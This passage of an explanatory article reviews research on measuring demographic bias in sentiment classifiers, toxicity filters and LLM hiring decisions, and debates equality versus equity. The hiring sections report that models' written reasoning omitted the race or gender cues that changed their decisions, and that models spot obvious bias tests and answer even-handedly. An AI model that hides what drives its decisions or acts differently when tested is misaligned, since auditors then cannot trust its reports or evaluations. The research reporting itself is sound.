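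Their other study, *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, examines a common shortcut for developers who lack labelled reviews in a language such as Japanese. They take a model pre-trained on many languages, train it on English reviews and use it on Japanese text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared this with a model trained entirely in the target language, and with a multilingual model trained on reviews in the target language. The average racial gap never disadvantaged the privileged group in any language or model. Gender gaps disadvantaged men in some cases and women in others. In Japanese, the single-language model had almost no average gender gap, while both multilingual models had a clear gap against men. An absolute metric would have recorded this as an increase in gender bias, and many readers would have assumed that the bias was against women.

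The grids of paired scores show which score changes produce such averages. In one of the two multilingual Japanese models, most of the gap came from sentences whose scores shifted between neutral and mildly positive or negative. The other model, trained on English reviews, gave the top score too readily to sentences about women. The German racial gap jumped when the researchers switched to a multilingual model trained on German reviews, because that model repeatedly gave the lowest score to sentences about minorities. Training on English reviews instead reduced the average gap, but many of the remaining errors were still shifts from very positive to very negative.

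*Bias Beyond English* reports a similar contrast within German. The word-counting model flipped sentences from very positive to very negative when they mentioned a minority, while the BERT model more often moved them from neutral to negative. If a company sends only very negative reviews to its complaints team, the flips would change which reviews the team sees, but most of the smaller shifts would not.

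### Language models that make decisions

Companies now use language models to screen job applicants, and researchers have adapted the paired test to decisions like these. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan, grant a visa or award a scholarship. A language model wrote the scenarios, and the researchers kept only those in which "yes" was good for the person. They filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 prompts, and recorded the probability that Claude would answer "yes" to each.

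Their signed measure compares each group with a white man aged 60. They chose white and male because those groups have historically been privileged, and 60 for statistical convenience. The measure uses the log odds of a yes, log(p/(1 − p)), because a probability already close to 1 has little room to rise. A score of +1 is equivalent to raising a 50% chance of a yes to 73%.

Claude 2.0 was more likely to say yes to women, non-binary people and non-white people than to the white male baseline. It was less likely to say yes to older people. When the prompts conveyed race and gender through names instead of stating them, the racial gaps shrank, and the gap for Black people was no longer significant. The names may be partly responsible, since human raters assigned only 58% of the Black names to the intended race. An absolute metric would have shown discrimination by both age and race, but not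 that it disadvantaged older people and favored Black people.

Tamkin and colleagues removed most of both effects by adding a warning that discrimination for or against any group was illegal, but later tests showed that this fix was fragile. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models instructions not to discriminate and real résumés with only the names or other signs of group membership changed. In a simple test, the gaps in interview rates were below 2 percentage points. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared. All of these gaps favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

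When Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's company description, the gaps stayed about the same, which suggests that such passages don't explain the direction of the gaps. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's group, and its written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of them. The effect could be detected only by comparing decisions on the two versions of each résumé, and the sign of the difference was needed to tell which group it favoured.

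### Newer models in hiring tests

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest of the recent comparisons, covers 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. It copies a method from labour economics in which researchers send employers matched applications under distinctively Black and distinctively white names. Each model read 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings and decided whether to offer a phone interview.

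GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, returned "yes" for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. A field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American firms had found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results would not be significant after a correction for the number of models tested. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models tested, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and two, including GPT-5.4-mini, had no significant gap.

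Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The evidence for the newer generation is strong, but only one model represents the older one. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, already leaned towards women and non-white people in the test by Tamkin and colleagues. The difference may therefore depend as much on who trained a model as on when it was trained.

Gao and colleagues also report how many pairs changed in each direction, which is enough to calculate an absolute metric. The last column below is the flip rate.

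| Model | Yes only to the white name | Yes only to the Black name | Signed gap (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 2.3% |

GPT-3.5-turbo's flips favour white names by more than two to one. GPT-5.4-mini's are almost evenly split, although its higher flip rate makes it look more biased. Gemma-4-31B has the lowest flip rate of the five models but a significant lean towards Black names. GPT-oss-120b has no significant lean, but the name changed its answer in more than one pair in nine. Those changes matter to individual applicants even if neither race loses on average, but race isn't necessarily the cause. The pairs differ in both first name and surname, and comparing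 two white names might produce nearly as many flips.

Several other tests from 2026 also found that models favour women. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which uses a Japanese setting, five models together scored female candidates higher than identical male ones, by an average of about a fifth of the standard deviation of the gaps. The gap was largest for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and not significant for Llama 3.3 70B. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men. The models did not consistently favour or disfavour non-binary candidates in hiring decisions, but generally rated their qualifications highest. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which searched more broadly for influences that models do not mention in their reasoning, found 22 gender biases, all favouring women,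 and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities.

Safety training is the most commonly suspected cause. Developers train models not to disadvantage marginalised groups, and the models may overcorrect. Tamkin and colleagues suggested this in 2023, and also that the people who rate answers during training may have different preferences from the average voter. *Biases in the Blind Spot* hypothesises similar explanations, as do Gao and colleagues. To test them, researchers would need to run the same pairs through a model before and after its safety training.

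### Tests that find the opposite, or nothing

Some recent tests find that models favour women, but *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for salary estimates. The study asked five models to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 résumés, in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. Each model did this once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

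But the versions also differed in wording. A male version might call the candidate "decisive" where the female version said "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in such terms. To separate the two influences, the researchers changed 300 of the résumés so that some paired a man's name with the "female" wording and others paired a woman's name with the "male" wording. The "male" wording raised the estimate in all eight cases they tested. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in four of the eight, by between 1.19% and 1.99%. Much, but not all, of the original gap therefore came from the adjectives and job phrases.

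This removes part of the conflict with the interview tests. GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points in the study by Gao and colleagues, and in the salary study it favoured men only because of the wording. Once the wording was fixed, the name made no significant difference. The DeepSeek results are harder to reconcile. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose women more often for interviews, while the DeepSeek model in the salary study estimated salaries 1.47% higher for a man's name when it played the ordinary recruiter. This may be because the tasks differ. A model that estimates a salary may be predicting what employers pay, and employers pay women less on average, whereas a decision to interview someone is not a prediction of that kind.

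In the salary study, the gap favoured men on some résumés and women on others. Every model favoured men on average, but an average of absolute gaps could not have shown this. It would also have made Keita and colleagues appear to agree with the studies that found models favouring women, since all of them would have reported "gender bias" of some size.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports the most sceptical result. The researchers sent five models 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage, and changed only the applicant's name. None of the 36 comparisons they had fixed in advance showed a significant gap after correction for the number of tests. The test did detect artificial gaps that the researchers had planted, so a lack of sensitivity does not fully explain the result. The order of the candidates did matter, and being listed first helped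 an applicant as much as any demographic effect they measured.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models nearly always recognised an obvious bias test. When two applications compared side by side had the same content, the models declared a tie, whether the detail that differed was race or a hobby. A result of no bias may therefore partly reflect how easy the test is to spot. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) reviews earlier tests and finds contradictory results even for the same models. It similarly proposes that pairs differing only in the group lead models to give carefully even-handed answers, and that less obvious prompts can bring back biases that training was meant to suppress. Karvonen and Marks's results fit the first claim better than the second. Their more realistic prompts did bring out larger gaps, but these favoured Black candidates and women, which is unlikely to be the bias that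 developers set out to suppress.

### Gaps that come from the test sentences

Sometimes the wording of the test sentence produces the gap. English speakers often mention that a person is Black but seldom that a person is white, so "a white cartoonist" sounds odd while "a Black cartoonist" sounds fairly ordinary. Linguists call the form that needs the extra word "marked". A template that names the race in both versions therefore compares ordinary text with unusual text.

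Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, looked for the consequences in three sets of templates and six racial groups. One set contains neutral job descriptions, such as "A {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." They trained language models from several families to classify sentiment and counted how often each model misclassified a positive or neutral sentence as negative. On one of the other sets, most models made this mistake significantly more often for sentences about white people than for the average group. The models also misclassified sentences about white people as positive less often than average. Results for white and African American people were often similar. Models prompted to classify the sentences without extra training showed a similar pattern.

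The signed gap could mean that these models are prejudiced against white people, but Kohankhaki and colleagues think the unusual wording is a more likely cause. This explanation is plausible, though they did not test it directly, for example by comparing "a white cartoonist" with "a cartoonist". The gap may also be a real response to texts that specify "white". If such texts are often arguments about race, a model could reasonably associate the word with negative sentiment without treating white people any worse in the great majority of texts, which do not mention that they are white. The researchers became suspicious of their templates because the gap ran in an unexpected direction, which an absolute metric would have hidden.

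The same mechanism can push a gap in the opposite direction when only the minority version carries a label, as in Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' comparison of "the Turk" with "him". This could explain some of the racial gaps in their German and Japanese tests. It cannot be the full explanation, because their Spanish and English tests use names for both groups, and the average gap did not disadvantage the privileged group there either.

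Names avoid the label, but a first name can also suggest someone's age, social class or place of birth. A pair that differs only in the name also leaves out the other things that tend to differ between groups on real résumés. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, used population statistics to build 60,800 résumés that keep those differences. They separated the effect of group membership through job-relevant qualifications from its effect through stand-ins for race or gender. Across eight models, they found five patterns of discrimination that overall gaps between groups did not reveal. A single average can miss such patterns when the two effects have opposite signs and cancel, as gaps in opposite directions do in a signed mean.

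## Equality, equity and whether equal gaps do equal harm

When a test shows that a classifier favours one group, the ideals of equality and equity offer different ways to judge how bad that is and whether the reverse would be equally bad. Under equality, a classifier should treat groups the same, so any gap is the same kind of fault whichever group it disadvantages. Under equity, treatment should take account of existing disadvantage, so the same gap can matter more for one group than for another.

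For scores, equality means that both versions of a pair should get the same score if they deserve the same score, and that a signed mean of +0.12 is as bad as one of −0.12. Equity is less definite. In its mild form, the target is still zero, but a gap against the minoritised group counts for more than an equal gap against the privileged group. In a stronger form, a gap in the minoritised group's favour is acceptable, or even desirable, because it makes up for disadvantage elsewhere. The mild form is much easier to defend for sentiment analysis, because a sentiment score describes a text, and scoring a lukewarm review as enthusiastic because it mentions a woman does not make up for disadvantage elsewhere.

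### Reading one result in two ways

In the Japanese gender test by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, switching to a multilingual model created a clear gap against men. On the equality reading, this made the bias worse by as much as an equal gap against women would have. On the mild equity reading, the switch made the bias worse, but by less. On the stronger reading, it may have done no harm.

The racial results are easier to interpret, because a gap against a minority is a fault under both equality and equity. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues do not rely on equity when they advise developers to be particularly alert to racial bias. They give this advice because researchers often overlook racial gaps, which were more widespread and generally larger than gender gaps.

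The two ideals also conflict when a developer has to choose between two biased models. Suppose one has a signed mean of +0.05 on gender, against women, and the other has −0.10, against men. A developer committed to equality picks the first because its gap is smaller. A developer who thinks a gap against women is three times as serious as an equal gap against men picks the second, since three times 0.05 is 0.15, which is more than 0.10.

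Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, examined research on the trade-off between a model's accuracy and its fairness. They found that most of it measures fairness by how nearly equal some statistic, such as an error rate, is across groups. They argue that this confuses fairness with equality, and give affirmative action as a counterexample. A university that takes account of applicants' unequal opportunities departs from strict equality in order to be fair, so its policy would score badly on a metric of strict equality.

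The affirmative action example shows that equality is not the only serious conception of fairness, but it does not show that equality is the wrong one for a classifier score. A university place directly benefits the disadvantaged applicant who receives it, whereas a score helps or hurts people only through how somebody uses it. Many Americans also consider affirmative action unfair, as Cooper and Abrams acknowledge, so the example will not persuade them.

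### The argument for unequal harm

The best argument for equity in this setting is that equal gaps can do unequal harm. It rests on three separate premises:

1. Disadvantage accumulates. Members of a minoritised group already face more unfavourable decisions, from people and from other software, so one more does greater damage.
2. Some errors repeat an existing stereotype, and these hurt more than errors that do not.
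3. Groups differ in their power to contest errors, so an error against a less powerful group is more likely to stand.

All three claims are empirical, and if any one of them is true, two gaps of the same size can do different amounts of harm. Each may be true for some groups but not others. Giving the gaps different weights also requires the moral claim that the seriousness of a gap depends on how much harm it does.

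### Accumulated disadvantage

Suppose a person's burden is the number of wrongful refusals and removals they have suffered, and harm is the square of that burden. One more error then adds 1 to the harm of a person who starts at 0 (from 0 to 1), but adds 7 to the harm of a person who starts at 3 (from 9 to 16).

The conclusion depends entirely on the assumed curve:

| If harm equals | Cost of one more error, starting at 0 | Cost of one more error, starting at 3 |
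|---|---|---|
| the square of the burden | 1 | 7 |
| the burden itself | 1 | 1 |
| the square root of the burden | 1 | 0.27 |

Real cases could fit any of these rows. Someone with savings can absorb one refused loan but perhaps not a fourth, which suggests that each refusal does more harm than the one before. But an author may barely notice the twenty-first time a website removes one of their posts, even though the first removal came as a shock. The accumulation premise therefore combines two empirical claims, that one group starts with a heavier burden and that an extra burden does more harm to people who already carry more. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second.

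Cooper and Abrams mainly support the first claim, that the same event can harm some people more than others. American lenders long refused loans to qualified Black applicants, and the resulting records wrongly mark many of those applicants as likely defaulters. A model trained on the records repeats the mistake, and a researcher who checks it against the same records will find it accurate because they contain the same errors. Cooper and Abrams borrow the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's phrase "compounding injustice" for this. They also criticise researchers who treat supplying a piece of personal data as equally burdensome for everyone, since a transgender person risks more by disclosing their gender identity than other people do. These arguments from history and example are good reasons to accept the first claim, but they do not establish the shape of the curve.

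For software errors to accumulate on the same people, different systems must also err in the same direction. The evidence on this is mixed. Sentiment models mostly score text about racial minorities lower, while most recent language models favour Black applicants in hiring tests or show no significant bias. A Black applicant might lose by one system and gain by another. The premise may still hold, because disadvantage from sources other than software also counts, but a tester can't assume that every system a person encounters adds to that disadvantage.

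Even if the curve does get steeper, group averages misdescribe many members. Suppose half of a minoritised group starts with a burden of 0 and the other half with 6. With the squared curve, one more error does 1 unit of harm to each member of the first half and 13 to each member of the second. The average is 7, which matches nobody in the group. A member of the privileged group who starts at 6 also suffers 13 units of harm, but that harm would be counted as minor if weights were assigned by group. If burden is what matters, weighting by group is a rough substitute for weighting by burden, which isn't possible for a tester who has only the text.

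Group size can reverse the comparison too. If a privileged group has 900 members who start at 0 and a minoritised group has 100 who start at 3, one extra error for everyone causes a total harm of 900 in the larger group and 700 in the smaller one, although each member of the smaller group is harmed seven times as much. Whether total harm or harm per person should decide is a moral question. Averages over test pairs do not address it because they don't include the size of each group.

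### Errors that repeat a stereotype

The most direct test of the stereotype premise used image search instead of text. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) began by asking 80 people whether they thought Americans associated each of 80 objects with men or with women. More than half of the participants identified a stereotype for only 13 objects, including handbags for women and trucks for men. Nobody identified one for 18 of the objects, including keyboards, which earlier researchers had treated as stereotypically male. This suggests that researchers' intuitions about which errors repeat a stereotype are unreliable.

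Another 100 people rated how personally harmful they found mistakes by photo-search software, on a scale from 0 to 9. Some mistakes repeated a stereotype, such as wrongly finding an oven in pictures of women, and others were neutral, such as wrongly finding a bowl. Women rated the stereotypical mistakes 1.06 points more harmful than the neutral ones. Among men, the difference was 0.18 points, which could easily be chance.

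A larger survey of 300 people had more mixed results. It asked whether mistakes made people feel upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. Women rated mistakes that repeat a stereotype 0.25 points worse than mistakes that go against one, while men rated them 0.34 points less bad. Men seemed to object particularly to mistakes such as finding lipstick in a picture of a man. The two reactions cancelled out in the overall average, as opposite gaps do in a signed mean.

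Wang and colleagues also showed 600 people search results with different kinds of mistakes, then measured their beliefs and attitudes, and how they labelled and captioned pictures. They found no significant differences between the groups. They suspect that such effects are too slow and diffuse to appear in a short experiment. That is plausible, but the evidence still supports only a narrow version of the premise, which is that women find errors that repeat a stereotype somewhat more upsetting. The study covered only gender, and reading a sentiment score may feel nothing like seeing a bad search result.

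Wang and colleagues argue that designers should give the men's reactions less weight if those reactions come from anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people. That is a judgment about whose distress deserves attention. If designers may discount some of the harm that people report, surveys of harm alone cannot determine how much weight each harm gets.

Stereotypes do not always work against the minoritised group. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect that sentiment models score men lower because texts associate them with aggression. If they are right, this gap also repeats a stereotype, so any argument for giving such gaps extra weight applies to it too.

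### Why the weights change with the group, place and task

Wang (2025), who also led the image-search study, argues more broadly against treating all groups as interchangeable in *Identities are not Interchangeable*. Papers on fair machine learning often define a "protected attribute" as a variable that could stand for race, gender or anything else, and apply the same method to all of them. Wang thinks this misses harms specific to one group.

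One example is the detection of microaggressions, which are subtle and often unintended slights. Calling a Black person "articulate" can be one, because it may imply surprise, but the same compliment to a member of another marginalised group is unlikely to come across that way. A test that swapped the group in "She is so articulate" and required equal scores would therefore mark a correct detector as unfair.

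Wang's other main example is a well-known benchmark for stereotypes in language models. Its designers collected 16 stereotypes from the literature, such as that women should not be in science and engineering and that Asians are bad at driving. They then enlarged the dataset by applying every template to every group. This produced the sentence "Asians should not be in the STEM fields", which is insulting but is not a stereotype of Asians, and may even be the reverse of one. A model that reacts differently to this sentence and the one about women could be responding to a real difference between the two sentences.

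Wang asks for an explicit justification whenever someone applies a method developed for one kind of identity to another, but the argument does not imply that every group needs its own metric. Wang says that a hiring gap harms any group and may be worth measuring for all of them. The harms of typecasting, by contrast, depend on the group. The assumption that Asian people are good at maths has associated harms that the same assumption about women lacks. General methods also have an advantage, because researchers can quickly extend them to groups they have neglected, such as disabled people.

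This argument supports the claim that equal gaps can do unequal harm, but it makes fixed weights harder to defend. A religious minority in one country is the majority in another, and caste matters greatly in India but is absent from most American tests. A developer who sells one classifier in India and the United States would need two sets of weights, and people in each country would dispute them. Categories can also be too broad for a single weight. Disabled people, for instance, may have less in common with one another than the label suggests.

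Whether equality is the right target also depends on the task, and may differ between attributes within the same product. Wang criticises a popular test of language models' decisions for covering both loans and dates, because considering gender is wrong when approving a loan but reasonable when choosing a date. For a chatbot that teaches algebra, Wang suggests that developers might require identical treatment of girls and boys, but that for race they should also consider adapting word problems to a student's culture and language, which some research has found to help.

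### The power to contest an error

An error does less harm if the person affected can get it reversed, so equal error rates can still lead to unequal harm. Suppose a website's classifier wrongly removes 2% of the harmless posts from each of two groups. If one group gets half of these removals overturned and the other gets only a tenth overturned, 1% of the first group's harmless posts stay removed, compared with 1.8% of the second group's.

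Some groups might appeal less successfully than others, because appealing takes time, confidence, fluency in the website's language and some hope that a moderator will listen. Whether they do is an empirical question, and paired sentences cannot test it because a template has no author who could appeal. A website could test it by comparing how often different groups appeal and win, if it knew which groups its users belonged to.

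People can contest a pattern of errors only if somebody has noticed it. Wang points out that tests for racial bias often cover only Black and white people, and tests for gender bias only men and women. These tests don't measure gaps that affect multiracial or non-binary people, who then have no figures to support a complaint.

Even if this premise is true, it gives the weakest support for weighting scores. The unfairness in the example arises in the appeals process, so improving that process would address it directly. Weighting the classifier's errors would address it only indirectly, and would not help members of the privileged group who also have little power to appeal.

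### From unequal harm to unequal weight

Even if all three premises hold for some pair of groups, a defender of equality can reject the moral step and argue that an error wrongs an individual regardless of group. If software rejects a white applicant but would have selected the same applicant for an interview under a Black name, it has treated the applicant differently because of race. The applicant's complaint is no weaker because other white people are doing well or because a rejected Black applicant would have suffered more.

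Schulz, Lanzing and Martinez Brenner (2025) give some support to this objection in *Moving beyond harm*, where they argue that harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for discrimination. If a firm rejects an applicant because of race, the applicant has suffered discrimination even if they find a better job the next day. An applicant who loses a job to a stronger candidate may suffer badly without any discrimination. If gaps are wrong because they are discriminatory, two gaps can be equally wrong even though one does more harm.

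Schulz and colleagues want researchers to make injustice, meaning social structures that keep some groups down, the central idea in place of harm. On their view, a gap that fits into such a structure is a different kind of wrong from one that does not, however much harm each does, so the direction of a gap can still matter. Rejecting harm as the measure therefore doesn't decide between equality and equity.

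Researchers who measure bias seldom discuss any of this. Schulz and colleagues read 50 papers from 2022 on discrimination by language technology, chosen at random from 207, and found that only 22 contained any attempt to explain their moral claims. Most of the papers attributed the problem to "bias" without explaining why bias is wrong. A reader of such a paper cannot tell whether the researchers chose a metric that counts gaps in both directions equally because they believe in equality or because subtraction is convenient.

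One way to make the choice explicit is the framework in Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*. It uses a principle called fair equality of chances, which builds on economic and philosophical work on equal opportunity. A tester has to specify three things: the harm or benefit at stake, the morally arbitrary factors that should not affect who gets it, and the morally decisive factors that can justify a difference, such as need, rights or merit. A system h is fair if

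$$F_h(b \mid s, d) = F_h(b \mid s', d)$$

for every level d of the decisive factors and any two values s and s′ of the arbitrary ones. F is the distribution of the harm or benefit b. In words, people who are alike in every way that matters should face the same chances of each amount of harm, whichever group they belong to.

The formula treats all groups alike, but it is compatible with equity because the tester chooses what its terms measure. If b is the removal of a harmless post, the system is fair when it removes harmless posts about every group at the same rate, which is equality. If b is the damage that a removal does to the author, and removals damage one group's members more, then equal removal rates are unfair and the classifier should make fewer errors against that group. A tester could also count existing disadvantage as a form of need and include it in d, which would permit different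 treatment. Some disputes between equality and equity are therefore about whether to equalise scores or harm.

Truong and colleagues apply the framework to three popular metrics for stereotypes in generated text, one of which compares the sentiment of a language model's output when the prompt mentions different groups. They find that none of the three allows for any morally decisive factor, so under these metrics all groups warrant equal treatment by default. They consider this a mistake when the groups are occupations, since a person's occupation may justifiably affect the sentiment of a story. They aim to make such choices explicit so that people can debate them, and do not claim to settle which factors should count in which cases.

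### Why gaps in the favoured direction still need attention

Even those who accept equity also have a practical reason to treat gaps symmetrically. A gap shows that a classifier is responding to the group, and its direction may change with the task. DeepSeek models favoured women when choosing whom to interview and men when estimating salaries. A developer who dismissed the first result because it favoured women would have missed a warning about the second.

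Errors that the signed metric counts in a group's favour may not help anyone. If a company sorted customer reviews with the Japanese model that overrated sentences about women, the model might label a complaint about how staff had treated a woman as praise, and the complaint might never reach anyone who could act on it.

Tolerating gaps in one direction also gives developers less reason to find out why they occur. Large gaps in either direction can be a sign of a poor model, as with the erratic systems in the 2018 anger test. A developer can check equally carefully for gaps in both directions and still fix those against the minoritised group first, perhaps using a metric that prioritises the worse-off group.

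### Whether a gap measures harm at all

The argument so far depends on the size of a gap indicating something about harm, even if the same gap harms some groups more than others. Ungless questions this in *Oh, the humanity!*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Edinburgh. Ungless argues that bias is often a very poor proxy for harm, because the meaning of a difference between two scores depends on where people use the system and how those affected interpret and respond to it. From case studies of sentiment analysis, image generation and TikTok's video recommendation and moderation algorithms, Ungless concludes that rule-of-thumb attempts to reduce bias often do more harm than good.

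The toxicity model that replaced identity words with a placeholder had no gaps within pairs, but it could still get harmless sentences about both groups removed. In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that a system could show no bias on their test and still harm racial or gender groups. In their study of multilingual models, they add that without a particular application in mind, they can detect bias but cannot estimate which harms will follow.

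If a gap of 0.12 does no harm in one product and serious harm in another, neither equality, which counts the gap the same for both groups, nor equity, which might triple it for one of them, will measure harm. Sentiment scores can also miss harm altogether. Truong and colleagues note that patronising praise may get a good sentiment score, so a model could condescend to one group in every sentence and show no gap, or even a gap in that group's favour.

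They suggest that designers decide what to measure by considering how often a harm occurs in practice, how severe it is and how it falls on different groups. They also suggest asking the people affected, who may judge its severity differently from outsiders. A template test provides little of this information. Its sentences are not a sample of real texts, so the share of pairs with a gap does not show how often anyone would encounter one. Severity depends on the setting. They say a 1% rate of offensive replies might be acceptable in a general-purpose chatbot, but not in one that offers mental health support. The sign of a gap shows which of two groups has the lower scores, but only someone who knows how the product uses those scores can say whether that group is worse off.

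## Toxicity and hate speech pairs that should not get the same score

Equal scores are right for "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight", but arguably wrong for asymmetric counterfactuals such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Such pairs are especially hard to avoid when testing toxicity and hate speech classifiers, because whether a sentence attacks a group often depends on which group it mentions.

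### How a gap of zero can reward a mistake

Suppose a website flags comments that score above 0.5, and three invented classifiers score the pair as follows.

| Classifier | "That's so gay" | "That's so straight" | Gap | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | None |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Misses the insult |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | Flags the harmless sentence |

Only classifier A gets both sentences right, and it has by far the largest gap. A developer who wants the smallest gap would choose B or C. The metric gives no reason to prefer either, although B leaves an insult to gay people on the website and C removes a harmless remark.

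Keeping the sign of the score difference does not help and can mislead. Higher toxicity scores for sentences about gay people disadvantage them when the comments are harmless, because the website removes ordinary mentions of them, but protect them when the comments are attacks, because the website removes the attacks. If a classifier both flags harmless comments about gay people and misses attacks on them, the two errors push the signed mean in opposite directions and can cancel out, even though both hurt the same group.

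The obvious fix is to compare each pair's score gap with the gap it should have. If the insult should score 0.8 and the other sentence 0.1, the right gap is 0.7, so A's gap is exactly right and B's and C's are each off by 0.7. But then someone has to decide the right score for every sentence, and much of the appeal of paired sentences is that testers can produce thousands without labelling them. Researchers have therefore mostly looked for less laborious ways to keep asymmetric counterfactuals out of their tests and training data.

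### Training classifiers to give equal scores

Garg and colleagues also measured the effect of training a toxicity classifier to ignore which group a comment mentions. They trained their models on 160,000 Wikipedia comments that human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic, and measured score gaps mainly on a private collection from another internet forum, where identity words are more common. They used 35 of their 50 identity terms in training and kept the rest to test whether any improvement carried over to other words.

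They compared three methods with ordinary training:

- Blindness, the placeholder method mentioned earlier, closes the gap in every pair, including pairs that ought to have one.
- Counterfactual augmentation adds swapped copies of the comments to the training data and gives each copy the original's label. If "That's so gay" carries the label "toxic", the copy "That's so straight" gets that label too, which is wrong.
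- Counterfactual logit pairing leaves the data alone and penalises the model for scoring the two versions differently.

Logit pairing works by changing the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x' \in \Phi(x)}\,|g(x) - g(x')|$$

The first sum is the usual penalty J for predicting the wrong label y. The second is the average distance between the logit g of the comment and those of its swapped versions. The logit is the raw number that the model converts into a score between 0 and 1. The developer chooses λ. When λ is zero, training is ordinary, and a larger λ penalizes differences between the versions' scores more heavily.

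The table shows the average absolute gaps.

| Training | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments, unseen terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.084 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 |
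| Logit pairing on non-toxic comments only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.095 |

Strong logit pairing almost eliminates the gap for the terms used in training, but reduces it only a little for other terms. Augmentation reduces the gap surprisingly little. The augmented model still gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.82 and "Some people are straight" 0.11, while logit pairing with λ = 5 gave both sentences 0.14.

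All the models were about equally good at telling toxic comments from non-toxic ones overall. Among comments that mention an identity term, the methods that closed the gap correctly passed more harmless comments but missed more toxic ones. Logit pairing with λ = 5 made almost the same group fairness trade-off as the placeholder model. With both, groups differed less in the share of harmless comments passed but more in the share of toxic comments caught. The weakest version of logit pairing, with λ = 0.05, reduced both differences.

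To find out why the models missed more toxic comments, Garg and colleagues compared ordinary training with logit pairing at λ = 5. The ordinary model alone caught 83 toxic comments with identity terms, and the logit pairing model alone caught 20. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual and none of the 20 did. So equal scores were the wrong target for about a third of the toxic comments that only the ordinary model caught.

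Perhaps the other 56 crossed the threshold only because the ordinary model treated identity words as evidence of toxicity. That treatment is unfair to harmless comments but happens to help detect toxic ones, and logit pairing removes it. A developer could probably recover some of these detections by lowering the threshold. That is less likely to work for the 27, where the identity word is part of what makes the comment toxic.

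### Enforcing equality only on harmless comments

To avoid most asymmetric counterfactuals, Garg and colleagues suggest requiring equal scores only when the original comment is non-toxic.

The number of pairs that should get different scores depends on which sentence the tester starts from. If a tester fills the blank in "That's so ___" with each of 50 identity terms, and only one version is an insult, then starting from the insult gives 49 swaps that all produce harmless sentences, so none of those pairs should get the same score. If the tester starts from a harmless version instead, 48 of the 49 swaps produce another harmless sentence and only one produces the insult.

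This is correct for any single comment, but it isn't enough for a whole dataset. If the dataset contained all 50 versions, the 49 harmless ones would each contribute one bad pair, and the insult would contribute the same 49 pairs in reverse order. The rule therefore depends on the other reason, that people mostly write stereotyped comments about the group the stereotype concerns. Hardly anyone writes "That's so Buddhist", so harmless comments seldom turn into insults when a tester swaps the group. This is plausible, but it needs evidence about what people write.

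In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) took 200 online comments that mention Islam and that at most a tenth of raters had considered toxic, and replaced the Islamic terms with Christian ones. Annotators judged that the swapped comment deserved the same label in every case where they reached a verdict. Smaller samples about Judaism, sexual orientation and transgender people gave the same result. When a language model rewrote the comments more freely, the label still applied in at least 96% of cases.

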